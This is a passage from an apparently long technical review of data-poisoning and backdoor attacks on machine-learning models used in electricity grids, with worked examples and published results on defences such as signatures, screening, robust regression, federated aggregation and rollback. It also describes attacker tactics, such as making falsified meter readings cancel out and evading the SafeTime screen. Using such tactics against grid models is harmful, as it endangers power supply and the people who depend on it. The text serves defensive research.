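Smart meters are the most obvious weak point because they are on customers' premises. Zhang and colleagues cite industry failure scenarios in which malware gives an attacker remote access to a meter, or weak encryption exposes the network that carries its readings. The meters also weaken the argument that an attacker would have to alter an impractically large share of the data. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* argues that large shares are realistic because organisations buy their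 sensors and control equipment from a few suppliers. Many devices therefore have the same vulnerability, and an attacker who has broken into one can compromise the others with almost no extra effort.

Suppose a utility bought equal numbers of meters from three manufacturers. A flaw in one manufacturer's meters could expose a third of all customers' readings, more than the 30% that Takiddin and colleagues tested as an extreme case. Using that access unnoticed would be harder, because if every affected meter reported too little, the utility would soon see that it was supplying much more energy than it billed. The attacker would have to make the changes roughly cancel out, for instance by moving reported consumption from one hour to another.

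A weather vendor's history file gives an attacker even wider reach because it can supply the temperature for every hour in the archive, so a single false file could affect every training record. It is also one of the easiest sources to check, but a false file could go unnoticed if nobody compares it with public station records.

Most of the optimization proxies that Agah, Li and Mohammadi discuss learn from examples generated by MATPOWER, a power-flow package that runs in MATLAB. Researchers then move the data into Python for training, and the paper calls this transfer a "notable intrusion vulnerability". It does not show how anyone would intrude, and its experiment altered the data directly. Someone who can rewrite a file during the transfer on an engineer's computer could probably change the training code too. An engineer can also rerun the solver on a sample of cases and compare its answers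 with the stored ones, so this route seems less worrying than customers' meters.

In federated learning, the assumption fails by design, because the operator has no central archive to guard. Agah and colleagues acknowledge that the argument from secure central training does not apply to systems with many agents. In the joint forecasts that Sievers and colleagues tested, the attacker was one of the participants. But PJM and NYISO run their own load-forecasting models, so for now this kind of poisoning mostly concerns systems that researchers have proposed.

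A utility that buys a pretrained model depends on data it may never see. Zhang and colleagues expect some utilities to outsource the training of complicated models to public cloud platforms. Jean and Kuniyilh allow their backdoor attacker to enter through the supply chain or through compromised grid devices that contribute training data. The model could contain a backdoor even if every record in the operator's own archive were accurate.

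The archive's defences may also become less dependable. *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports tests by the security company Frenos of how well ten AI models could plan attacks on industrial systems. Three models produced successful plans in about 90% of attempts. Frenos gave the models information about their targets and tested only planning, not break-ins, and the report does not mention training data. Still, an argument that relies on intrusion being difficult gets weaker as skilled planning becomes easier to obtain.

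### Other explanations for the gap

Poisoning takes more work to study than evasion, however likely researchers think it is. Ozbek and colleagues tested eleven detectors with three kinds of contamination at four levels, which makes 132 combinations to train, before any repeats. An evasion study of the same detectors could train each one once and attack it as often as needed. Agah and colleagues describe poisoning as computationally demanding. The extra computation is a weak explanation for the lack of poisoning studies on small load forecasters, which can train in minutes, but it could well have discouraged experiments on larger networks.

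Tools for evasion are also easier to find. Only six of the 34 papers that Sánchez and colleagues surveyed provided source code, and only four, all about evasion, provided code for the attack itself. Someone new to the subject would naturally start with those, and even Agah, Li and Mohammadi adapted an evasion method to build their poisoning attack.

Sánchez and colleagues suggest that early work on adversarial examples in computer vision, which had alarming implications for self-driving cars, created momentum for similar research in other fields, including smart grids. They offer this to explain why so few papers study attacks on availability or confidentiality, but it would explain the lack of poisoning research just as well.

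The scarcity of real grid data hampers both kinds of research, though it probably hampers poisoning research more. Testing evasion requires a model and some plausible inputs. A realistic poisoning experiment also requires knowing how a utility collects and checks its records, how long it keeps them and how it retrains its models. Outsiders can't easily learn these details from a public dataset.

None of these explanations rules out the one that Agah and colleagues give. Ozbek and colleagues independently report that most studies of industrial anomaly detectors implicitly assume trustworthy training data. But that assumption may result from the research gap rather than cause it, since researchers who test only evasion will normally train on clean data. To find out, someone would have to ask researchers why they chose evasion, or find papers that give the security of training as their reason.

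### Real incidents

Attackers have repeatedly broken into power companies. Zhang and colleagues describe how a phishing email gave attackers access to the business network of a Ukrainian utility. That attack showed that intruders could open breakers at substations. The researchers take malware in Mumbai's energy management system as proof that an intruder can steal and manipulate operating data, and they also cite a 2021 ransomware attack on a renewable-energy company.

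They don't describe any of these as an attempt to poison a machine-learning model, and Agah and colleagues cite no real case either. The evidence that poisoning can harm grid models therefore comes from experiments, not from a documented attack on a working grid.

The lack of a known poisoning case is only weak reassurance. Until recently, few grid operators relied on machine learning for much besides forecasting, so there was little to attack. Poisoning is also easy to miss. If a forecasting model does badly in one heat wave, it may seem to need better data on air conditioning, and investigators who find malware have little reason to examine old training records. The known intrusions show that attackers can get some of the access that poisoning requires, but we don't know whether anyone has wanted to use it that way.

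### Official guidance and law

Government agencies no longer take the security of training data for granted. In May 2025 the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published *AI Data Security*. It lists maliciously modified data among the main risks to AI systems, along with weaknesses in the data supply chain and gradual changes in the data. Its recommendations include recording where data came from and using digital signatures to detect later changes. Signatures would reveal edits to archived data but could miss false readings from a compromised meter, because those readings could carry valid signatures.

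In December 2025, CISA and partners including Australia's cyber security agency followed this with principles for using AI in operational technology, the computers and controllers that run physical equipment. They advise operators to secure the operational data that AI systems use and to make sure people can oversee and override those systems. Both documents are voluntary.

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes mandatory standards for the bulk grid, has also been examining AI in system operations. Its cyber security standards focus on equipment whose failure or misuse could affect the grid within 15 minutes. A server that only stores training data might not meet that test, because altered records do no harm until the operator next retrains the model. If so, the access controls assumed to keep training data secure could be weaker than those for the control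 room.

The US National Academies planned a public workshop on AI in the electricity system for October 2026. According to Georgia Tech's *GT Cybersecurity Expert Helping to Chart the Future of AI* (2026), Saman Zonouz, whose laboratory has shown that manipulated data can deceive AI systems, was to lead the cybersecurity session. Zonouz wants a grid that keeps operating safely even after an AI system has failed or been compromised by an attacker, a goal that does not depend on training data being secure.

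Article 15 of the EU AI Act explicitly covers poisoning. It requires high-risk systems to include, where appropriate, measures against attempts to manipulate training data or pretrained components, and against inputs designed to cause mistakes. Developers of systems that keep learning in service must also reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. A theft detector has a problem of this kind if the thieves it misses are labeled "honest" in its later training data.

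Sánchez Collado writes that the Act's high-risk category explicitly includes energy networks, but in electricity supply the category covers only AI systems intended as safety components. A forecaster that helps schedule generators might or might not qualify. The Act's recitals exclude components used solely for cybersecurity, which would leave out many intrusion detectors.

An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act lists, including electricity supply, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate.

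## Protecting the training data and the trained model

Laws and guidance leave the choice of protections largely to the developer. Some protections check the data before training, some limit the effect of false records during training, and others test or constrain the finished model. An operator would probably need several, because each fails in a different way.

### Records of origin and signatures

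A record of origin shows which meter, vendor or program produced a value, when the value arrived and who has changed it since. It can't show whether the value is correct, but it lets a utility remove bad data later. If a manufacturer announces a flaw in one type of meter, the utility can use these records to find every reading from those meters and retrain the model without them, instead of guessing which readings to delete.

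Digital signatures make it possible to detect changes to a record after it is signed. The meter's software calculates a hash, a short value derived from the reading, and signs it with a secret key. The training software checks the signature with a matching public key. If an intruder changes a stored load from 40 to 80 megawatts, the hash no longer matches and the software can reject the record. This works only if the key stays secret and the software checks every record before each retraining. It cannot detect readings that were already false when the meter signed them.

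Utilities also change records for good reasons, such as correcting a month of readings from a faulty meter. If staff add the correction as a new signed entry instead of overwriting the old one, the operator can later reconstruct the exact training data for each version of the model.

### Screening for suspicious records

The simplest screening methods flag outliers, so they rely on false records lying far from genuine ones. Liang, He and Chen's 2019 attack on load forecasting evaded such a check.

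Some poisoned examples are suspicious because they lie much closer to one another than genuine examples do. Gulciftci and Gursoy (2025), in *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models*, studied one such attack, which places mislabelled examples near the centre of another class, where an outlier screen could easily miss them. A screen that flagged examples with unusually near neighbours found all the poison in two image collections and raised no false alarms. However, Gulciftci and Gursoy designed it for this one attack. A load archive contains many genuine near-copies, such as the same hour on two similar Tuesdays, and the screen might flag those too.

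A backdoor leaves evidence in the outcomes recorded after its trigger. The backdoored forecaster in an earlier section learned to forecast 30 megawatts too low because the attacker had paired the trigger with recorded loads that were 30 megawatts too low. An attacker can vary the trigger, but must falsify the outcomes consistently for the model to learn the backdoor.

*The Target Betrays the Trigger* (Obioma, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes SafeTime, a screen built on this principle. SafeTime looks for movements that are unusual for the time of day and recur in the same shape, within one series or across several. It then replaces the training targets of each suspicious series with estimates from the other series. The operator doesn't need any data known to be clean.

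One test of the SafeTime defence used 321 series of electricity data, 30% of which the attacker had poisoned. Without a defence, the trigger brought an average of 85.4% of forecasts for the attacked series closer to the attacker's chosen values than to the true ones, across six forecasting models. With SafeTime, the figure was 2.3%. Ignoring outlying points during training was practical only in some cases, and in those the attack succeeded about 90% of the time with or without it.

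SafeTime assumes that the attacker has altered a minority of the series and that the rest can predict them. An attacker who knew exactly how SafeTime worked gave up 95 of 96 poisoned series and kept a working backdoor in the last one. SafeTime also does worse when there are few series. On a weather dataset with 21 series, it flagged eight before anyone had poisoned the data, and replacing their targets raised the forecast error by 4.4%. NYISO, with eleven load zones, would be closer to this case than to the one with 321 series.

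### Regression that limits the pull of extreme records

Least-squares regression squares each error, so one large error can outweigh many small ones. Robust regression uses a loss that grows more slowly with the error. In the four-point archive with one false label, least squares gives a weight of 15.33 instead of 10, while minimizing the sum of the absolute errors gives exactly 10. With absolute errors, each record counts in proportion to its temperature, so the genuine records at one, two and three degrees together outweigh the false one at four.

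If the attacker also doubles the three-degree label, the false records count for 7 and the genuine ones for 3, and the weight rises to 20. In this case the robust method does worse than unprotected least squares, which would have given 18.33.

Luo, Hong and colleagues (2022) ran an early large-scale test in *A robust support vector regression model for electric load forecasting*. Their model ignores errors below a set tolerance and counts larger ones in proportion to their size. It also weights each record between 0 and 1, and the weight falls quickly as the record's error departs from the typical error. They trained the model on two years of hourly loads from the 2012 forecasting competition and tested it on a third, unaltered year. The attack raised a random share of the training loads by varying percentages that averaged 50%.

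| Training loads altered | Least squares | Absolute error | Robust support vector model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.22% | 5.33% | 5.38% |
| 40% | 17.41% | 5.19% | 5.27% |
| 70% | 32.52% | 20.56% | 9.58% |
| 70%, with half the variation in size | 32.43% | 31.77% | 28.25% |
| 90% | 41.98% | 39.62% | 32.14% |

The table gives the average forecast error. Without an attack, the robust model is almost as accurate as least squares. With 70% of the loads altered, its error was less than a third as large. In the fourth row, the share of altered loads and the average increase are the same, but the robust model has almost no advantage.

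This is probably because widely varying increases make the false records inconsistent with one another, so the genuine ones form the largest consistent group. When the increases are similar, the false records form the largest group. An attacker who wanted high forecasts would have little reason to vary the increases. In another test, the attack raised every load by amounts averaging 15%, and all the methods had errors of 11 to 13%.

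Luo and colleagues did not test a slowly growing bias or false temperatures. False temperatures could be harder to handle because a robust loss limits the effect of a record's error but not the effect of an extreme input, so one false record at an extreme temperature can still change the weight substantially.

### Poison designed to look ordinary

Attacks have also improved since 2022. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* considers an attacker who balances damage against the risk of detection. Each false record stays near the genuine data and does less harm, but the attacker uses more of them. The attacker knows the training data and the model but not the defence.

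The tests covered loan interest rates, heart disease, house prices and the energy use of household appliances. Three established defences protected poorly against the stealthy attacks. One discards the records with the largest errors, one uses a robust loss and one looks for records with unusual gradients. Against the stealthiest attack, most of them produced larger errors than an undefended model. That attack also does the least damage, so a defence that discards genuine records can easily add more error than it prevents.

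Most defences of this type must also be given the share of the data that is false, which an operator is unlikely to know. The paper proposes an alternative, BayesClean, which estimates how uncertain a linear model's predictions are and rejects records that fall too far outside the expected range. It did better than most of the other defences when more than about 20 to 30% of the data was poisoned. None of these tests used data from a grid operator, but the results are a reason not to rely on robust regression alone.

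### A poisoned detector at run time

ul Abdeen, Roy and colleagues (2024), in *Defense against Joint Poisoning and Evasion Attacks*, studied how poisoned training data weakens the detection of later attacks. In their system, central software sends power commands to inverters, the devices that connect solar panels and batteries to the grid. A detector at each inverter uses linear regression to predict the command it should receive from local demand and the inverter's maximum output. It raises an alarm if the real command differs from the prediction by more than a threshold. If the training history contains false commands, the prediction is wrong, so false commands can pass and genuine ones can trigger alarms.

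Their defence uses the Huber loss, which for an error $r$ is

$$h(r)=\begin{cases}\tfrac12 r^2 & |r|\le\lambda\\ \lambda\left(|r|-\tfrac12\lambda\right) & |r|>\lambda\end{cases}$$

Small errors count as they do in least squares, but an error's influence on the fit stops growing once the error reaches $\lambda$. A low $\lambda$ limits the influence of false records more tightly, but the model also learns less from genuine extremes. To set $\lambda$ and the alarm threshold, ul Abdeen and colleagues look for the pair that detects attacks best on a small trusted dataset. This is a nested problem like the poisoning attacker's, except that the operator solves the outer part.

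The training data consisted of 1,000 untrusted records and 200 trusted ones from a simulated 13-bus feeder. The comparison method used least squares, with a threshold tuned on the same trusted records. The table shows how well each detector caught commands that an attacker had changed by 40% at run time.

| Poisoned share of untrusted data | Size of poisoned changes | Attacks caught, least squares | Attacks caught, joint defence | Correct alarms, least squares | Correct alarms, joint defence |
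|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40% | 55.8% | 59.3% | 86.2% | 93.9% |
| 30% | 100% | 47.3% | 63.2% | 44.5% | 91.3% |

Under the heavier poisoning, the ordinary detector missed more than half of the attacks, and more than half of its alarms were false. Its overall accuracy was 71.1%, compared with 83.6% for the joint defence. Under the lighter poisoning, the two detectors caught similar shares of the attacks.

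The joint defence still missed more than a third of the falsified commands. The attacker changed commands by fixed percentages without adapting them to the detector, so an attacker who did adapt them might evade detection more often. The method also depends on experts having labelled the 200 trusted records correctly.

### Why adversarial training does not protect the archive

Adversarial training alters the inputs of each training example but keeps the label, on the assumption that the label is correct. If the label is wrong, the model learns to give the wrong answer for a range of similar inputs.

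Suppose the operator trains the four-point forecaster to withstand temperature errors of up to half a degree. The weight is still 10 with clean labels and 13.6 with the last label changed to 80. That is better than the 15.3 from ordinary training, because a smaller weight makes the forecast less sensitive to temperature errors, but every forecast is still 36% too high. Kamoona and colleagues note that adversarial training defends against inputs altered at run time and does not address poisoning.

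### Combining updates in federated learning

A federated-learning server can check only the updates it receives. In the earlier example, nine utilities sent a weight of 10 and a compromised one sent 60, which moved the average to 15. The median of the ten values is still 10, and so is the trimmed mean, which leaves out the highest and lowest values before averaging.

Both methods assume that most participants are honest. *Securing One-Class Federated Learning Classifiers Against Trojan Attacks in Smart Grid* makes the same assumption for theft detectors. Its server updates the shared model from a participant whose final layer is close to the median across all participants. None of these defenses would have helped in Sievers and colleagues' clusters of two households, where there is no honest majority and the median of two values is their average.

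Honest participants can also send different weights. If genuine weights range from 7 to 13 because utilities have different climates, an attacker who sends 13 looks like a utility in a hot region. Taking the median may exclude the influence of a utility that really is in a hot region, and the shared model would then suit that utility badly.

*Byzantine-Resilient Federated Multi-Agent Optimization Framework for Cyber-Secure Interconnected Microgrids* (2026) instead gives less influence to participants whose attack detectors perform badly, especially those that keep raising false alarms. In a poisoning test, this cut the error in the combined update by 98.62%, while plain averaging failed badly. But false alarms are easier to notice than missed attacks. A participant whose poisoned updates make the shared detector miss attacks might keep a good score unless the server has a set of confirmed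 attacks for testing.

### Freezing part of the model

Another approach avoids retraining most of the model on new data. The detector that Kamoona and colleagues propose has two parts. The first, a small neural network called the feature extractor, turns 15 consecutive sets of measurements into 1,350 numbers that describe how the signals change. The operator trains it once on verified data when the system is installed, then freezes its weights. A signed hash of the weights, kept in secure hardware at the substation, reveals any later tampering. The second part, XGBoost, classifies events from these numbers. The operator retrains only this part, for example every month or quarter.

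They ran their label-flipping test from the earlier section on XGBoost with and without the frozen extractor.

| Attack labels flipped | Macro-F1, frozen extractor | Macro-F1, XGBoost alone | Attacks caught, frozen extractor | Attacks caught, XGBoost alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.928 | 0.899 | 98.8% | 98.2% |
| 10% | 0.919 | 0.900 | 97.2% | 96.3% |
| 30% | 0.861 | 0.857 | 87.5% | 86.0% |
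| 50% | 0.667 | 0.669 | 57.8% | 55.8% |

XGBoost alone withstood poisoning slightly better than the hybrid detector. With 10% of the labels flipped, the hybrid's macro-F1 fell by 0.9 percentage points, which the paper presents as evidence of resilience, but XGBoost's didn't fall at all. Averaged over all levels of poisoning, XGBoost degraded by 28.3% and the hybrid by 29.7%. The hybrid's main advantage is its higher score before poisoning.

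XGBoost alone has no learned features for false labels to distort, so this comparison can't show what freezing achieves. A better test would compare the frozen neural network with one retrained on the same false labels. Neighbouring examples share 14 of their 15 sets of measurements, so unless the training and test examples came from separate recordings, near-copies of training examples in the test set may have inflated all the scores.

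The design depends on the first dataset being clean, as Kamoona and colleagues acknowledge. If that dataset was poisoned, every later version of the classifier would use the frozen extractor's distorted features, even if all the new labels were correct. The hash would still match because nobody had changed the poisoned weights. A full repair would require retraining the extractor from scratch on better data, and then retraining the classifier.

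Changes in the grid cause a similar problem, because faults produce different currents as inverters replace large spinning generators. The frozen extractor might then give almost the same 1,350 numbers for a new kind of fault and for an attack, and even a retrained classifier could not tell them apart. The operator would need a second verified dataset, possibly when attackers have more ways in than they did when the system was installed. Kamoona and colleagues suggest watching for shifts in the extracted numbers as a sign of poisoning, but a changing grid would also shift them.

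### Testing the model and going back

A trusted test set contains records that someone has checked independently and that never enter the training archive. Before putting a new model into service, the operator runs both the new and the old model on this set and compares their results.

The test can miss poisoning that affects conditions it doesn't cover. A forecaster poisoned through its heat-wave records would pass a test on mild days, and no set of genuine data can be relied on to reveal a backdoor. The test set also needs enough attacks to distinguish a real drop in detection from chance. The 200 trusted records in the inverter study included 40 anomalies. With 40 attacks, a fall in detection from 95% to 90% means two more misses, which could easily be chance. With 1,000 attacks, it means 50 more, but few utilities have anywhere near that many confirmed attacks.

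Trusted data can also help trace the cause of a model's errors. The DUTI method looks for the training records that most influence the errors on a trusted set. It generally did well in the tests of stealthy poisoning, but poorly on house prices.

If a new model fails, the operator can roll back to a saved version. Running every saved version on the same trusted set helps find a clean one. If the error jumps between the March and April versions, the operator can restore the March version and first inspect the data added since. An attacker who adds poison gradually leaves no such jump, so keeping some versions for years makes sense, and a small model takes little storage. An old version won't have learned about recent changes in demand, so it can only be a stopgap.

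### Limits on the output

Limits on a model's output can reduce the harm even when no one knows how the model went wrong. LOOP-LC, the optimization proxy whose solutions stayed feasible after poisoning, has the grid's limits built into its calculations. A load forecaster has no equivalent limits, but an operator can compare its forecasts with those of a simple backup model.

Suppose the software rejects any forecast that differs from the backup model's by more than 1,000 megawatts, and the backup forecast is normally within 500 megawatts of the actual load. On a normal day, an accepted forecast can then be wrong by at most 1,500 megawatts, and the operator could plan its reserve for an error of that size. The backup model must not learn from the same archive as the main model, or false records could shift both forecasts together.

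An attacker can still do damage within the limit. A forecast that was 900 megawatts too low every hot afternoon might never trigger a rejection. A tighter limit would help, but it could make the software reject a correct forecast during a record heat wave, when a simple backup is likely to be least accurate.

### How often to retrain

A model that is rarely retrained becomes less accurate as the grid changes. Suppose new solar panels reduce midday load by 0.3% a month. A forecasting model retrained once a year would overestimate midday load by about 3.6% just before its next retraining, twice ISO-NE's 1.8% target for average error in the cooler months. With monthly retraining, the error from this cause would stay near 0.3%.

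Monthly retraining also gives false records twelve chances a year to reach the weights, compared with one for annual retraining, and every refit needs its own screening and testing. Kamoona and colleagues retrained their classifier in 4.7 seconds and suggest that hourly or daily updates would be practical. But if staff need two days to check the data for each refit, monthly retraining requires 24 working days of checking a year, and daily retraining would have to rely on automatic checks. However, frequent retraining can weaken evasion attacks that rely on old weights, as elShehaby and Matrawy found for general network traffic.

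An operator can retrain often without using the newest data. If it holds new records for 60 days before adding them to the training archive, it can still refit the model monthly and has time to find some of the false records through bills, inspections and corrected readings. In the solar example, the delay would add about 0.6% to the midday error. Some false records would still go unnoticed, as ERCOT's long-undetected pricing anomalies suggest.

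Retraining only when errors rise avoids unnecessary refits but gives an attacker some control over when the model is retrained. Someone who falsifies live inputs can make a sound model look out of date. If the operator then retrains on data that includes those inputs, the evasion attack becomes a poisoning attack. Checking the inputs before retraining would reduce this risk.

Operators can also update different parts of a model at different rates. An operator could refit a forecaster's response to temperature once a year on carefully checked data, and each month adjust only the overall level of the forecast, keeping it within 5% of its annual value. Recent false records could then move the forecast by no more than 5% until the next annual refit. As with the frozen detector, the disadvantage is that the model would be slow to learn real changes. If many customers bought air conditioners in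 the spring, it would not learn the new response to heat until after the summer.
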